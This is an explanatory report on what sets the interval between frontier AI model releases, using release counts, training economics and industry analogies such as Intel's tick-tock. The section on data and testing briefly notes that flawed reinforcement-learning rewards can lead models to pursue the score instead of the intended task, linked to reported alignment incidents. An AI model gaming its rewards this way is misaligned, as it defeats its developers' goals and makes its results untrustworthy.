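# What sets the interval between frontier AI model releases, and whether it could be lengthened

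## What counts as a release, and how often releases come

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. The handful of companies that develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called labs. The release interval is the number of days between two successive releases. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, stayed ahead of every rival for almost a year. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released new models on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday, according to a CNBC report cited in IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026).

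The interval matters to customers because they switch models as new ones come out. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Switching takes work, and according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), software tuned for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in late July could fail on Opus 5.5 two months later because the newer model rejects one of the old settings. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 14 October, less than six months later. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI start-up Runpod, called "model fatigue" among buyers a real problem.

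The interval also limits how long outside testers can study a model before another replaces it. A lab that wants more testing can make time for it by delaying a release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests, after determining that its hacking ability could reach the "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework.

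### From training to release

A lab first trains a base model to predict text, using a very large body of data. It then trains the model further, a stage called post-training, to make it more capable or better behaved. Part of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A lab can post-train the same base model several times and release each result, which is one reason the intervals between releases have shortened.

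Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for an initial assessment during base model training, when that training ends, and again before deployment. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment. Microsoft repeats both assessments every six months because post-training can change a model after it has passed.

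Then the lab's own staff start to use the model, a stage known as internal deployment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how, before release, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. During this stage, a lab's best model is stronger than anything the public can use.

A preview gives selected outsiders access before general release. Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities when the company announced it in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research group that tracks AI progress. On 9 June, Anthropic made a model in the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available with safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a weaker model. GPT-6 Astra went through the same two steps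 much faster. Selected organizations had access on 3 September, and OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days".

Some labs also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. A lab cannot take weights back once people have copied them, but it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's measure.

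A model's "release date" can mean any of several dates. Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The dates below are launch dates, taken from the labs' notices or Epoch AI's database. Astra's launch date is 3 September, when the first organizations received it.

### Three intervals

People who say releases are speeding up may mean any of three intervals. The lab interval is the time between one lab's major models. The industry interval is the time between major models from any lab. The lead interval is the time between models that take first place on a common index.

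*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) measured the lab and industry intervals from 67 releases by seven labs between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026, leaving out image and video models and counting same-day launches as one. The lead interval is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale so that models released years apart can be compared. The averages in the table come from Segreto, except for Anthropic's figure after June 2026, which extends the same rule with the company's own launch dates. The last row comes from Epoch AI.

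| Interval, in days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab interval, OpenAI (average) | – | 103 | 52 | 35 to mid-July |
| Lab interval, Anthropic (average) | – | 116 | 55 | 29 to mid-July, then 26 to 9 November |
| Industry interval, seven labs (average) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 to mid-July |
| Lead interval (longest lead that began in the year) | 352 | 98 | 61 | 84 |

The industry interval has shrunk the most and is the easiest to misread. Suppose seven labs each release a model every 56 days, independently of one another. Releases then arrive every 56/7 = 8 days on average. If seven more labs join on the same schedule, the average drops to four days, though no lab is releasing more often. Segreto points out in *The Release Clock* that much of the fall in the industry interval reflects new entrants.

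The interval therefore depends heavily on which labs and models are counted. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-made tally of ten labs with a looser definition of a major model, finds one release every 17.4 days in 2023 and every 4.3 days in 2025. Segreto's figures for those years are 38 and 14 days. For 2026 up to 22 September, 新智元 counts 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese developers shortens the interval to about six days. To estimate how often labs release models, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) discarded benchmarks that track checkpoint variants, which are slightly different saved versions of one model, because these variants appear "orders of magnitude faster" than flagship models.

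Minor releases are less likely to distort the lead interval, because a model counts only if it takes first place. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites Epoch AI's finding that the median stay in first place was about seven weeks for the 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

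The seven-week figure, however, calls for some caution. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, however small, and notes that several leads would be longer if only statistically significant changes counted. It also recalculates old scores as new benchmarks come in, which can change the record of which models led and when. In the June data, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so the leader did not change. In the ranking on Epoch AI's *Models* page after Astra's launch, Fable 5 has 163 and OpenAI's best April model has 162, so the lead did change on 9 June. That later ranking implies new leaders on 23 April, 9 June, 1 September and 3 September 2026, with gaps of 47, 84 and 2 days.

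Different indexes give different leaders. Claude Opus 4.8 topped one leading ranking for about a week, as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* recounts, but never led Epoch AI's. On the index that Keenable used, the average of the last five gaps between leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Leads seem to be much shorter than in 2023, but it is unclear whether they are still getting shorter.

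### How the counting rule changes the answer

Anthropic's 2026 releases are a good test because the company published a date for every launch. The table is based on Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and the Fable 5.2 announcement, and leaves out the small Haiku models.

| Model | Launch | Days since previous Opus | Days since previous model in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | – | – |
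| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | 73 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb | | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr | 70 | 58 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 | 42 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | | 21 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 Sept | | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 Sept | 60 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 Sept | | 6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov | | 42 |

Counting only Opus models, Anthropic's releases did not speed up after May. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5. Yet 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. The article does not list the models behind those averages, but Anthropic's release dates give the same figures for the four gaps from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (185 days in total) and the four from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 (105 days in total). The match could be a coincidence, since the article counts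 eight flagships for the year up to 22 September and the table has nine.

The interval between Anthropic's releases can be correctly measured either for one line of models or for the whole company. In June Anthropic added a line above Opus, so the company released models more often while each line kept roughly its old pace. Opus customers got a new model every two months, while a tester who examines all of the company's models got one about every four weeks.

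Other defensible counting rules give different results. If we count only Anthropic's best generally available model, which from June means Fable, the gaps after Opus 4.6 are 70, 42, 12, 84 and 69 days, with no clear trend. If we count only whole-number versions, the earlier interval of a year or more still holds. Opus 5 came 428 days after Opus 4, and GPT-6 Astra came 392 days after GPT-5. The average also depends on the start date. Segreto's average of 29 days for Anthropic in 2026 matches the gaps from Opus 4.6 onward, but including the 73-day gap before Opus 4.6, which began in November, raises it to 36.

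OpenAI's median interval, about 170 days in 2023 and 49 in early 2026, is similarly sensitive to which releases are counted. The 2023 figure rests on two gaps, 104 days from ChatGPT to GPT-4 and 237 days from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The 2026 figure is the median of three gaps in Epoch AI's dates (56, 28 and 49 days), and it counts GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. Without Codex, the gaps are 84 and 49 days and the median is 66.5. OpenAI sped up by either count, but not steadily. GPT-5.6 came 77 days after GPT-5.5, Astra came 56 days after that, and two cheaper GPT-6 models came 19 days after Astra.

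### Labs that have not sped up

Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the acceleration at individual labs. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted only distinct major versions and found that by June 2026 Anthropic had roughly tripled its rate, to six a year, while OpenAI had more than doubled its rate, to five. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models' weights, kept a steady rate. Epoch AI's dates suggest it slowed for a while, since 144 days passed between the releases of DeepSeek-V3.2, in December 2025, and V4.

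SwiftAlerts and Segreto both put Meta's release rate at zero, with nothing since Llama 4 in April 2025. Both missed Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026. But a year passed between the two models, so Meta belongs among the labs that slowed, at least until April 2026. By September it had released Muse Spark 1.3.

The two counts disagree about Google. SwiftAlerts reports a steady release rate through 2025 and then a burst in the second quarter of 2026, while Segreto reports that Google's average interval lengthened in 2026. Both counts end before Gemini 4, which Google began training in July, so they can support conclusions about Google only up to the middle of the year.

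### More releases and faster progress

A lab can release twice as often by making each improvement half as large. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*). On Epoch AI's index, it scored about two points above Opus 4.7, well within the uncertainty of either score.

More frequent releases can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose a lab's best model improves steadily by one point a month. If the lab releases once a year, the best public score stays flat for twelve months and then jumps by twelve points, so the public model trails the lab's best model by six points on average. If the lab switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point. The switch therefore raises the public score by an average of five and a half points on top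 of its usual growth, even though research is no faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and taking a daily value from that line. For the invented lab, the line climbs one point a month both before and after the switch. Daily values also keep a period with many releases from dominating the result, as it would if each release were one data point. Epoch AI ran its analysis on this version of the data and on three others (record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three labs, and the best score to date carried forward each day), then compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results.

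The conclusions held in all four versions. Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration: the Capabilities Index, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

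Progress did speed up, but not at the same time as releases. A separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when the best score began rising nearly twice as fast. Since the first reasoning models that September, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year. The ranking after Astra fits that rate, with the best score rising from 159 in March 2026 to 166 in September. Over those two years, Anthropic's and OpenAI's average intervals between releases fell by well over half, but the best score did not rise any faster.

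## How quickly a lab can produce a new model

The interval between a lab's releases can be shorter than the time it takes to make a model, because the lab can work on several models at once. Suppose a lab needs 40 days to prepare the code, data and experiments for a model, 30 days to train it and 20 days to test it. Each model takes 90 days to make. But if the lab starts preparing the next model as soon as the previous one goes into training, it finishes a new model every 40 days, which is the length of the slowest stage. If a second team shares the preparation, training becomes the slowest stage and the interval falls to 30 days.

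Real labs are more complicated because the stages compete for the same chips and staff. But the shortest possible interval still depends on the stage that holds up the others, and on how far the lab can shorten that stage or run it in parallel.

### The longest useful training run

More training on the same chips generally gives a better base model, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why letting a run go on for years would backfire. Chips and training methods keep improving during the run, while the lab is largely committed to the methods it had on the first day. Past a certain length, a rival that starts later finishes on the same date with a stronger model.

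To find that length, suppose a lab has a fixed budget and a deadline, and that the useful training it gets from one day of running grows at a continuous rate of g per year. If the run will last L years, starting one day later loses one day of training but makes each remaining day slightly more productive, which adds g × L days of training in total. Waiting therefore increases the total as long as g × L is more than 1, and the best length is L = 1/g.

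Epoch AI later updated the inputs: training methods improve about threefold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing as it did the year before. As continuous rates, these give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, so the best run lasts 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. The table applies the same growth rates to runs that all finish on the same day. The table's unit is one month of training with the chips and methods available a year before that day.

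| Length of run | Training per month | Total training | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.50 | 8.9 | 70% |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 12.0 | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 1.49 | 12.8 | 100% |
| 6 months | 2.01 | 12.1 | 94% |
| 3 months | 2.85 | 8.6 | 67% |
| 1 month | 3.60 | 3.6 | 28% |

A training run can be a couple of months shorter or longer than the best length with little effect. A lab that trains for six months gives up only 6% of the maximum, a small loss if it is worried about rivals. Even a one-month run can match the maximum if the lab spends about three and a half times as much, so the argument sets an upper limit on the length of a run but no lower limit.

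In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues' estimates of the longest training run worth doing ranged from 6.5 months to 3.6 years, depending on which improvements they counted. They expected the true figures to be lower. Uncertainty about progress makes long commitments unattractive. Hardware also breaks, and they cite Meta's logbook for one model, whose team could not train for more than a day or two without a failure. Labs that rent chips can also wait, then rent many more for a short time.

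The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expected it to reach the limit around 2027. Releases became more frequent over much of the same period, so training time is unlikely to have constrained how often labs released models.

### Better methods and scarce chips

The threefold figure for training methods may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a lab can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold. A sixfold rate would shorten the longest useful run from 8.6 months to 5.7. It would also let a lab match last year's model with a one-month run instead of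 a six-month run on the same chips, but labs want a better model, so they use much of the gain to increase capability.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That total includes post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

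A lab with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. With twice as many chips and no loss of efficiency, it would need about two weeks.

Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. A shortage of chips, whether from export controls or delays to a new generation of chips, may therefore lengthen the interval between releases mainly by slowing the experiments that come before the final training run.

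### Several releases from one base model

Post-training lets a lab get several releases from one base model. Suppose a base model takes six months to train and each round of post-training takes six weeks. A lab that releases each base model once has a new model every six months. If it instead post-trains the same base four times, with new reinforcement learning tasks in each round, and releases every result, it has a new model every six weeks. The next base model, trained in the meantime, is ready by the time the fourth version is out.

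The lab can also train small models largely on answers written by a large model, a method called distillation. A small model needs far less computing than a large one. If the lab adds one small model to each round, it averages a launch every three weeks while still training only two base models a year. OpenAI's launch of two cheaper GPT-6 models 19 days after Astra fits this pattern, though cheaper models can also come from their own training runs.

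Pretraining loss helps separate the two stages because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The figures below come from 机器之心's account of the two labs' data. The capability scores are based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, so they do not match the public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
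|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so losses can be compared only between models from the same lab. Anthropic released the three Sonnets between June 2024 and February 2025 with almost no change in loss. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

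Equal losses show that a lab could release stronger models without a better base model, though they don't prove that it reused the same one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. It also notes that the comparison may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces, and that OpenAI tested on a small amount of data.

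Base models have been improving quickly again since early 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November, and three unreleased models from August, September and November reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Anthropic either trained new base models only a month or two apart or kept training the ones it had. Repeated post-training of an unchanged base therefore explains the short intervals of 2024 and 2025 better than those of 2026.

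### Data, testing and capacity to serve users

Each round of post-training needs new material. For reinforcement learning, this means environments, which are tasks with a way to score the model's attempts. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended task, or to misbehave in other ways, and intensive training makes the problem worse. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to flawed environments. A lab that rushes this work may save a week but then spend longer than that repairing the model.

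Safety testing is harder to overlap with the other stages because testers need the finished model, and each new round of post-training can change it. Testers can prepare their tests in advance and automate many of them, but they cannot finish testing until the model is final unless the lab accepts results from an earlier version. Competitive pressure can lead a lab to accept those results or to cut testing short. Adding testers speeds up only the work that can be divided among them.

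A lab also needs enough chips to serve the model after launch, and those chips could otherwise run experiments or train the next model. A very large model may be ready for staff to use long before the lab has enough chips to offer it to everyone. Smaller and more efficient models ease this limit. 新智元 reports that Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at 40% less than its predecessor. If the cost of running the model fell by a similar amount, the same chips could handle two-thirds more usage.

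### How much of the research AI does

新智元 attributes the faster releases to AI helping to build its successors. Claude could lead under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These figures measure the share of the work that AI performs at one company, not how fast the work progresses.

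Those percentages make the link to shorter intervals look stronger than it is. If the 26% took no staff time, and staff time were the only thing delaying releases, Anthropic would finish the same work in 74% of the time. Its average interval of 46 days in the first half of 2026 would then fall to 34 days. It actually fell to 26 days, partly because the company had added a line of models above Opus. The calculation leaves out work that people lead with Claude's help, which may matter more.

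The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's average intervals halved between 2024 and 2025, before Claude could lead 1% of the work. The gap between Opus models then stayed at about two months while Claude's share rose from 12% to 26%.

Other measures suggest that AI makes staff much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. At OpenAI, by mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, according to 龙玥, in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. However, running time is a poor measure of useful work, and tasks such as deciding what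 to research or when to stop made up only a small part of what the agents did.

A lab speeds up less than its staff do, because experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough.

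The most conclusive evidence for one lab comes from an outside assessment of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

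A doubling at Anthropic is consistent with the steady rise in the best public score, because one lab can catch up with or overtake its rivals without the whole frontier moving faster. METR also looked at unreleased models, which the public score leaves out.

OpenAI's base models also began to improve faster in the same months, and the company says its computing power has grown considerably since 2025, so agents are not the only reason its researchers run more experiments. Labs also had more money to spend on chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. AI may have contributed to all of these changes, which makes its effect hard to isolate. On present evidence, AI probably speeds up development at Anthropic, but it explains little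 of the fall in release intervals before 2026.

If AI keeps making research staff faster, some other stage will limit the interval. In the invented lab, cutting preparation from 40 days to 10 shortens the interval only from 40 days to 30, because training, which takes 30 days, is then the slowest stage. Doubling the training chips cuts training to 15 days and the interval to 20, the time testing takes. After that, faster coding and more training chips do not shorten the interval further.

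Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. It also names chip production and electricity as possible limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR had found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic by October.

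### Finished models that wait

In September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on the company's own version of the capabilities index. In November it released Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4, and in early December the higher-scoring model was still unreleased. Anthropic also put Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through post-training as one batch, but Fable 5.2 launched 48 days after Opus 5.5.

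Supply may account for part of these delays. Larger models can take longer to train and test, and a model with a high score may still be too expensive or too dangerous to offer to the public. Chips, methods and staff determine the shortest interval between releases that a lab can sustain, which for Anthropic in late 2026 was under a month across all its lines. They do not explain why a lab ships a finished model this week rather than next month. A commenter on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that tests Epoch AI's model of training run length, thinks developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

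## Fixed schedules and replacement cycles in other industries

A lab with a finished model still has to choose a release date, and companies that sell other products have faced the same choice for decades. Some use time pacing, which means they set release dates in advance, such as every 18 months, and include whatever is ready by then. Others decide what a new version will contain and release it when it is ready. Others launch when a competitor does, or when they expect one to.

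Most companies mix these approaches, but the two lead to different decisions when plans go wrong. If an important feature is late, a time-paced company releases without it, while a company that releases when ready waits for it. If a rival launches early, a time-paced company keeps to its next scheduled date.

### Time pacing at computer companies

Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, studied how computer companies moved from one product to the next between 1993 and 1995. They compared six business units, identified by invented names, three with successful sets of products and three without. All three successful units had predictable intervals between products. Titan worked to an 18-month cycle, Midas replaced its core product every 24 months, and Cruising replaced each product every 12 months and the platform underneath it every 24. Intervals varied at the other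 three, and one of these, Saturn, had two projects that had been running for 15 years.

Regular dates made it easier to move people between projects. At Midas, a few senior engineers started on the concept for the next core product while the last one was going into manufacturing. The other engineers spent those six months on small experimental projects, then joined the work on the next core product. Where projects ended unexpectedly, managers had too few people at some times and too many at others. One manager at Wanderer couldn't staff a project that needed about ten people, and it finished late.

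Midas once broke its schedule to answer a competitor, releasing an extra product between two core ones. This tied up developers and delayed the next core product. Developers and salespeople were also confused about how the products differed, and core sales suffered. The managers vowed never to do it again. But competition could still affect the schedule itself. Cruising was considering shortening its interval to nine months to keep up with rivals.

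The study has two weaknesses as evidence for time pacing. Brown and Eisenhardt counted a unit as successful partly because its projects were on schedule, and staying on schedule is easier for a company that plans around regular dates. The successful units also shared other habits, such as clear responsibilities and low-cost experiments with future products, so the effect of regular dates alone is unknown. Later results do support time pacing. All three successful units led their markets after the study, while NewWave, a fast-growing unit without regular intervals, fell well short of expectations.

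### Intel's tick-tock

For about a decade until 2016, the chipmaker Intel improved its processors in two alternating steps. A "tick" moved an existing chip design to a new manufacturing process with smaller transistors. A "tock" then introduced a new design on that same process. For example, Nehalem was a new design on a 45-nanometer process, Westmere moved that design to 32 nanometers, and Sandy Bridge was a new design at 32 nanometers (Computer Power User, 2013). Intel took each step every two years, so it had a new product about once a year.

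New manufacturing processes and new chip designs both tend to have early problems. Intel alternated them so that it would never face both kinds at once, according to SemiAccurate's *Why Intel’s Tick-Tock model had to die* (2013). If, for example, each independently had a 20% chance of a serious problem, a chip that combined them would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) of at least one and a 4% chance of both. If both went wrong, engineers would have to work out which fault came from the design and which from the factory.

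If Intel splits the changes between two chips, the chance of at least one problem over the two years is still 36%. But problems are easier to handle, because each chip has only a 20% chance of one and engineers know where to look.

The schedule also helped coordinate designers, factories and customers. Intel made most of its chips in its own factories, so its designers had to know which manufacturing process would be available and when. Computer makers could plan around its regular launches.

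The schedule broke down when smaller transistors became harder to make. Problems with the 14-nanometer process significantly delayed the Broadwell chips, as Fox Business' *Did Intel Corporation Just Redefine "Tick-Tock"?* recounts. In a filing for 2014, Intel still described a "regular and predictable upgrade cycle" but expected a new design "approximately every two to three years". In March 2016, The Next Web's *Intel is ditching its tick-tock chip development strategy* reported that Intel had given up the two-step cycle.

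Intel replaced its tick-tock cycle with a three-step cycle of new process, new design and optimization. According to bit-tech's *Intel kills off the tick-tock development cycle*, the company now aimed for a new process every three years or more, instead of every two. It still planned to meet "the yearly market cadence for product introductions", according to the annual report quoted in AnandTech's *Intel’s ‘Tick-Tock’ Seemingly Dead, Becomes ‘Process-Architecture-Optimization’*. The planned interval between products stayed at a year even though manufacturing improvements were arriving more slowly, so launch dates alone would not have shown the slowdown.

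### Competing with your own old products

A processor usually keeps working long after its owner could buy a better one. Once most potential customers own one, the seller can make further sales only by offering something good enough to replace it. This is the durable-goods motive for innovation, and it applies even to a seller with no rivals. In 2004, 82% of personal computer purchases were replacements, according to Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*

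Goettler and Gordon modeled the market for PC processors, in which Intel and AMD had 95% of sales. In the model, each company sets a price and a research budget every three months. If the research succeeds, its chip becomes 20% better. A bigger budget makes success more likely, and the same budget is more likely to succeed at a company that is behind, because it can learn from the leader. Customers compare the new chips with the one they own and can wait for better or cheaper chips. A customer who buys today is unlikely to buy again soon, so the companies have to consider how today's sales will affect later ones.

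They fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, performance, sales, costs and research spending, along with surveys of the processors people had at home. They then calculated what would have happened if AMD had never existed.

| Simulated outcome | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the best chip improves | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Average price | $194 | $297 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
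| Average improvement when a customer upgrades | 261% | 410% |
| Total company profits | $408 billion | $567 billion |
| Total benefit to customers, after the price they pay | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion |

The last two rows are totals over many years, with later years counting for less. Without AMD, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster, because higher prices would have made each upgrade more profitable. But customers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of faster progress. They would also have waited longer between upgrades, so each upgrade would have been a bigger improvement.

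Goettler and Gordon found that competition slowed innovation only under some conditions. If enough first-time buyers had been entering the market, Intel alone would have innovated more slowly than Intel and AMD together, because it would have depended less on replacement sales. Competition also sped up innovation when customers cared a lot about quality and little about price. When the simulated companies ignored the effect of today's prices on future sales, Intel and AMD together innovated slightly faster than Intel alone.

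The data also include no period when Intel had a monopoly, so the comparison depends on the model being right. The difference in innovation is so small that relying on its exact size would be unwise. The loss to customers is easier to believe because it comes mostly from a large rise in prices.

### Holding back a finished improvement

Goettler and Gordon assume that a company releases every successful improvement immediately. Borkovsky's model in *The timing of version releases* (2017) lets companies wait. Two companies pay for research and build up a stock of finished improvements. Every four months, each decides whether to release a new version. The cost of a release varies at random, and a company learns it just before deciding. Some improvements fail when they reach the market. A company may therefore prefer to save up several improvements and release them together when the cost is low.

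The companies can see each other's stocks of unreleased improvements, so these stocks can also discourage a rival. How the companies use them depends on how similar their products are.

If the products are very similar, most customers buy the better one, and companies that are nearly level spend heavily and release often. Suppose their current products are equally good, but one company has six finished improvements in reserve and the other has two. The first has about a 43% chance of releasing a new version in a given period, and the second has about a 4% chance. The second company also stops investing in research, which allows the leader to slow down too.

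In Borkovsky's model, when two companies sell moderately different products, the leader sometimes holds improvements back. The company that is behind cuts its research sharply, because a breakthrough would prompt the leader to invest more and release sooner. The leader can then wait until a release costs less. Both companies save money, but customers wait longer for better products. This pattern disappears in a version of the model where companies can't stockpile improvements, so every improvement reaches customers immediately.

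When companies' products are very different, the same starting conditions can lead to several outcomes. In some, a company that falls far behind its rival in unreleased improvements spends heavily to catch up before the rival can release its own, and neither company builds a lasting lead.

A higher release cost can make releases more frequent because it makes catching up more expensive, so a lead is safer and more valuable. When products were moderately different, raising the average cost from 40 to about 66 on the model's scale tended to make the market more lopsided, as companies competed harder for the lead. Above that level, the expense itself mattered more and competition weakened. Extra testing or paperwork before a release might therefore fail to lengthen the interval if it also protects the leading company.

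Borkovsky thinks the model fits packaged goods such as diapers and toothpaste best, but he also discusses web browsers. Microsoft and Netscape together released twelve browser versions from 1995 to 2001. By then Microsoft had about 90% of usage, and it did not release another version for five years. Internet Explorer 7 came out in 2006, after Firefox had begun to take Microsoft's users. This looks like a race followed by a rest, but Borkovsky attributes the race to something his model leaves out. Developers preferred to build websites for the most popular browser, which attracted still more users to it.

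### Why AI models are different

The durable-goods motive is much weaker for AI models because most customers rent them, paying by use or by the month. A lab can go a year without a new release and still earn money from its old model, as long as customers stay. It can also withdraw an old model, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, while Intel could not take back the chips it had sold. Models with published weights are closer to processors, because the lab's next model has to be better than the copy customers already have.

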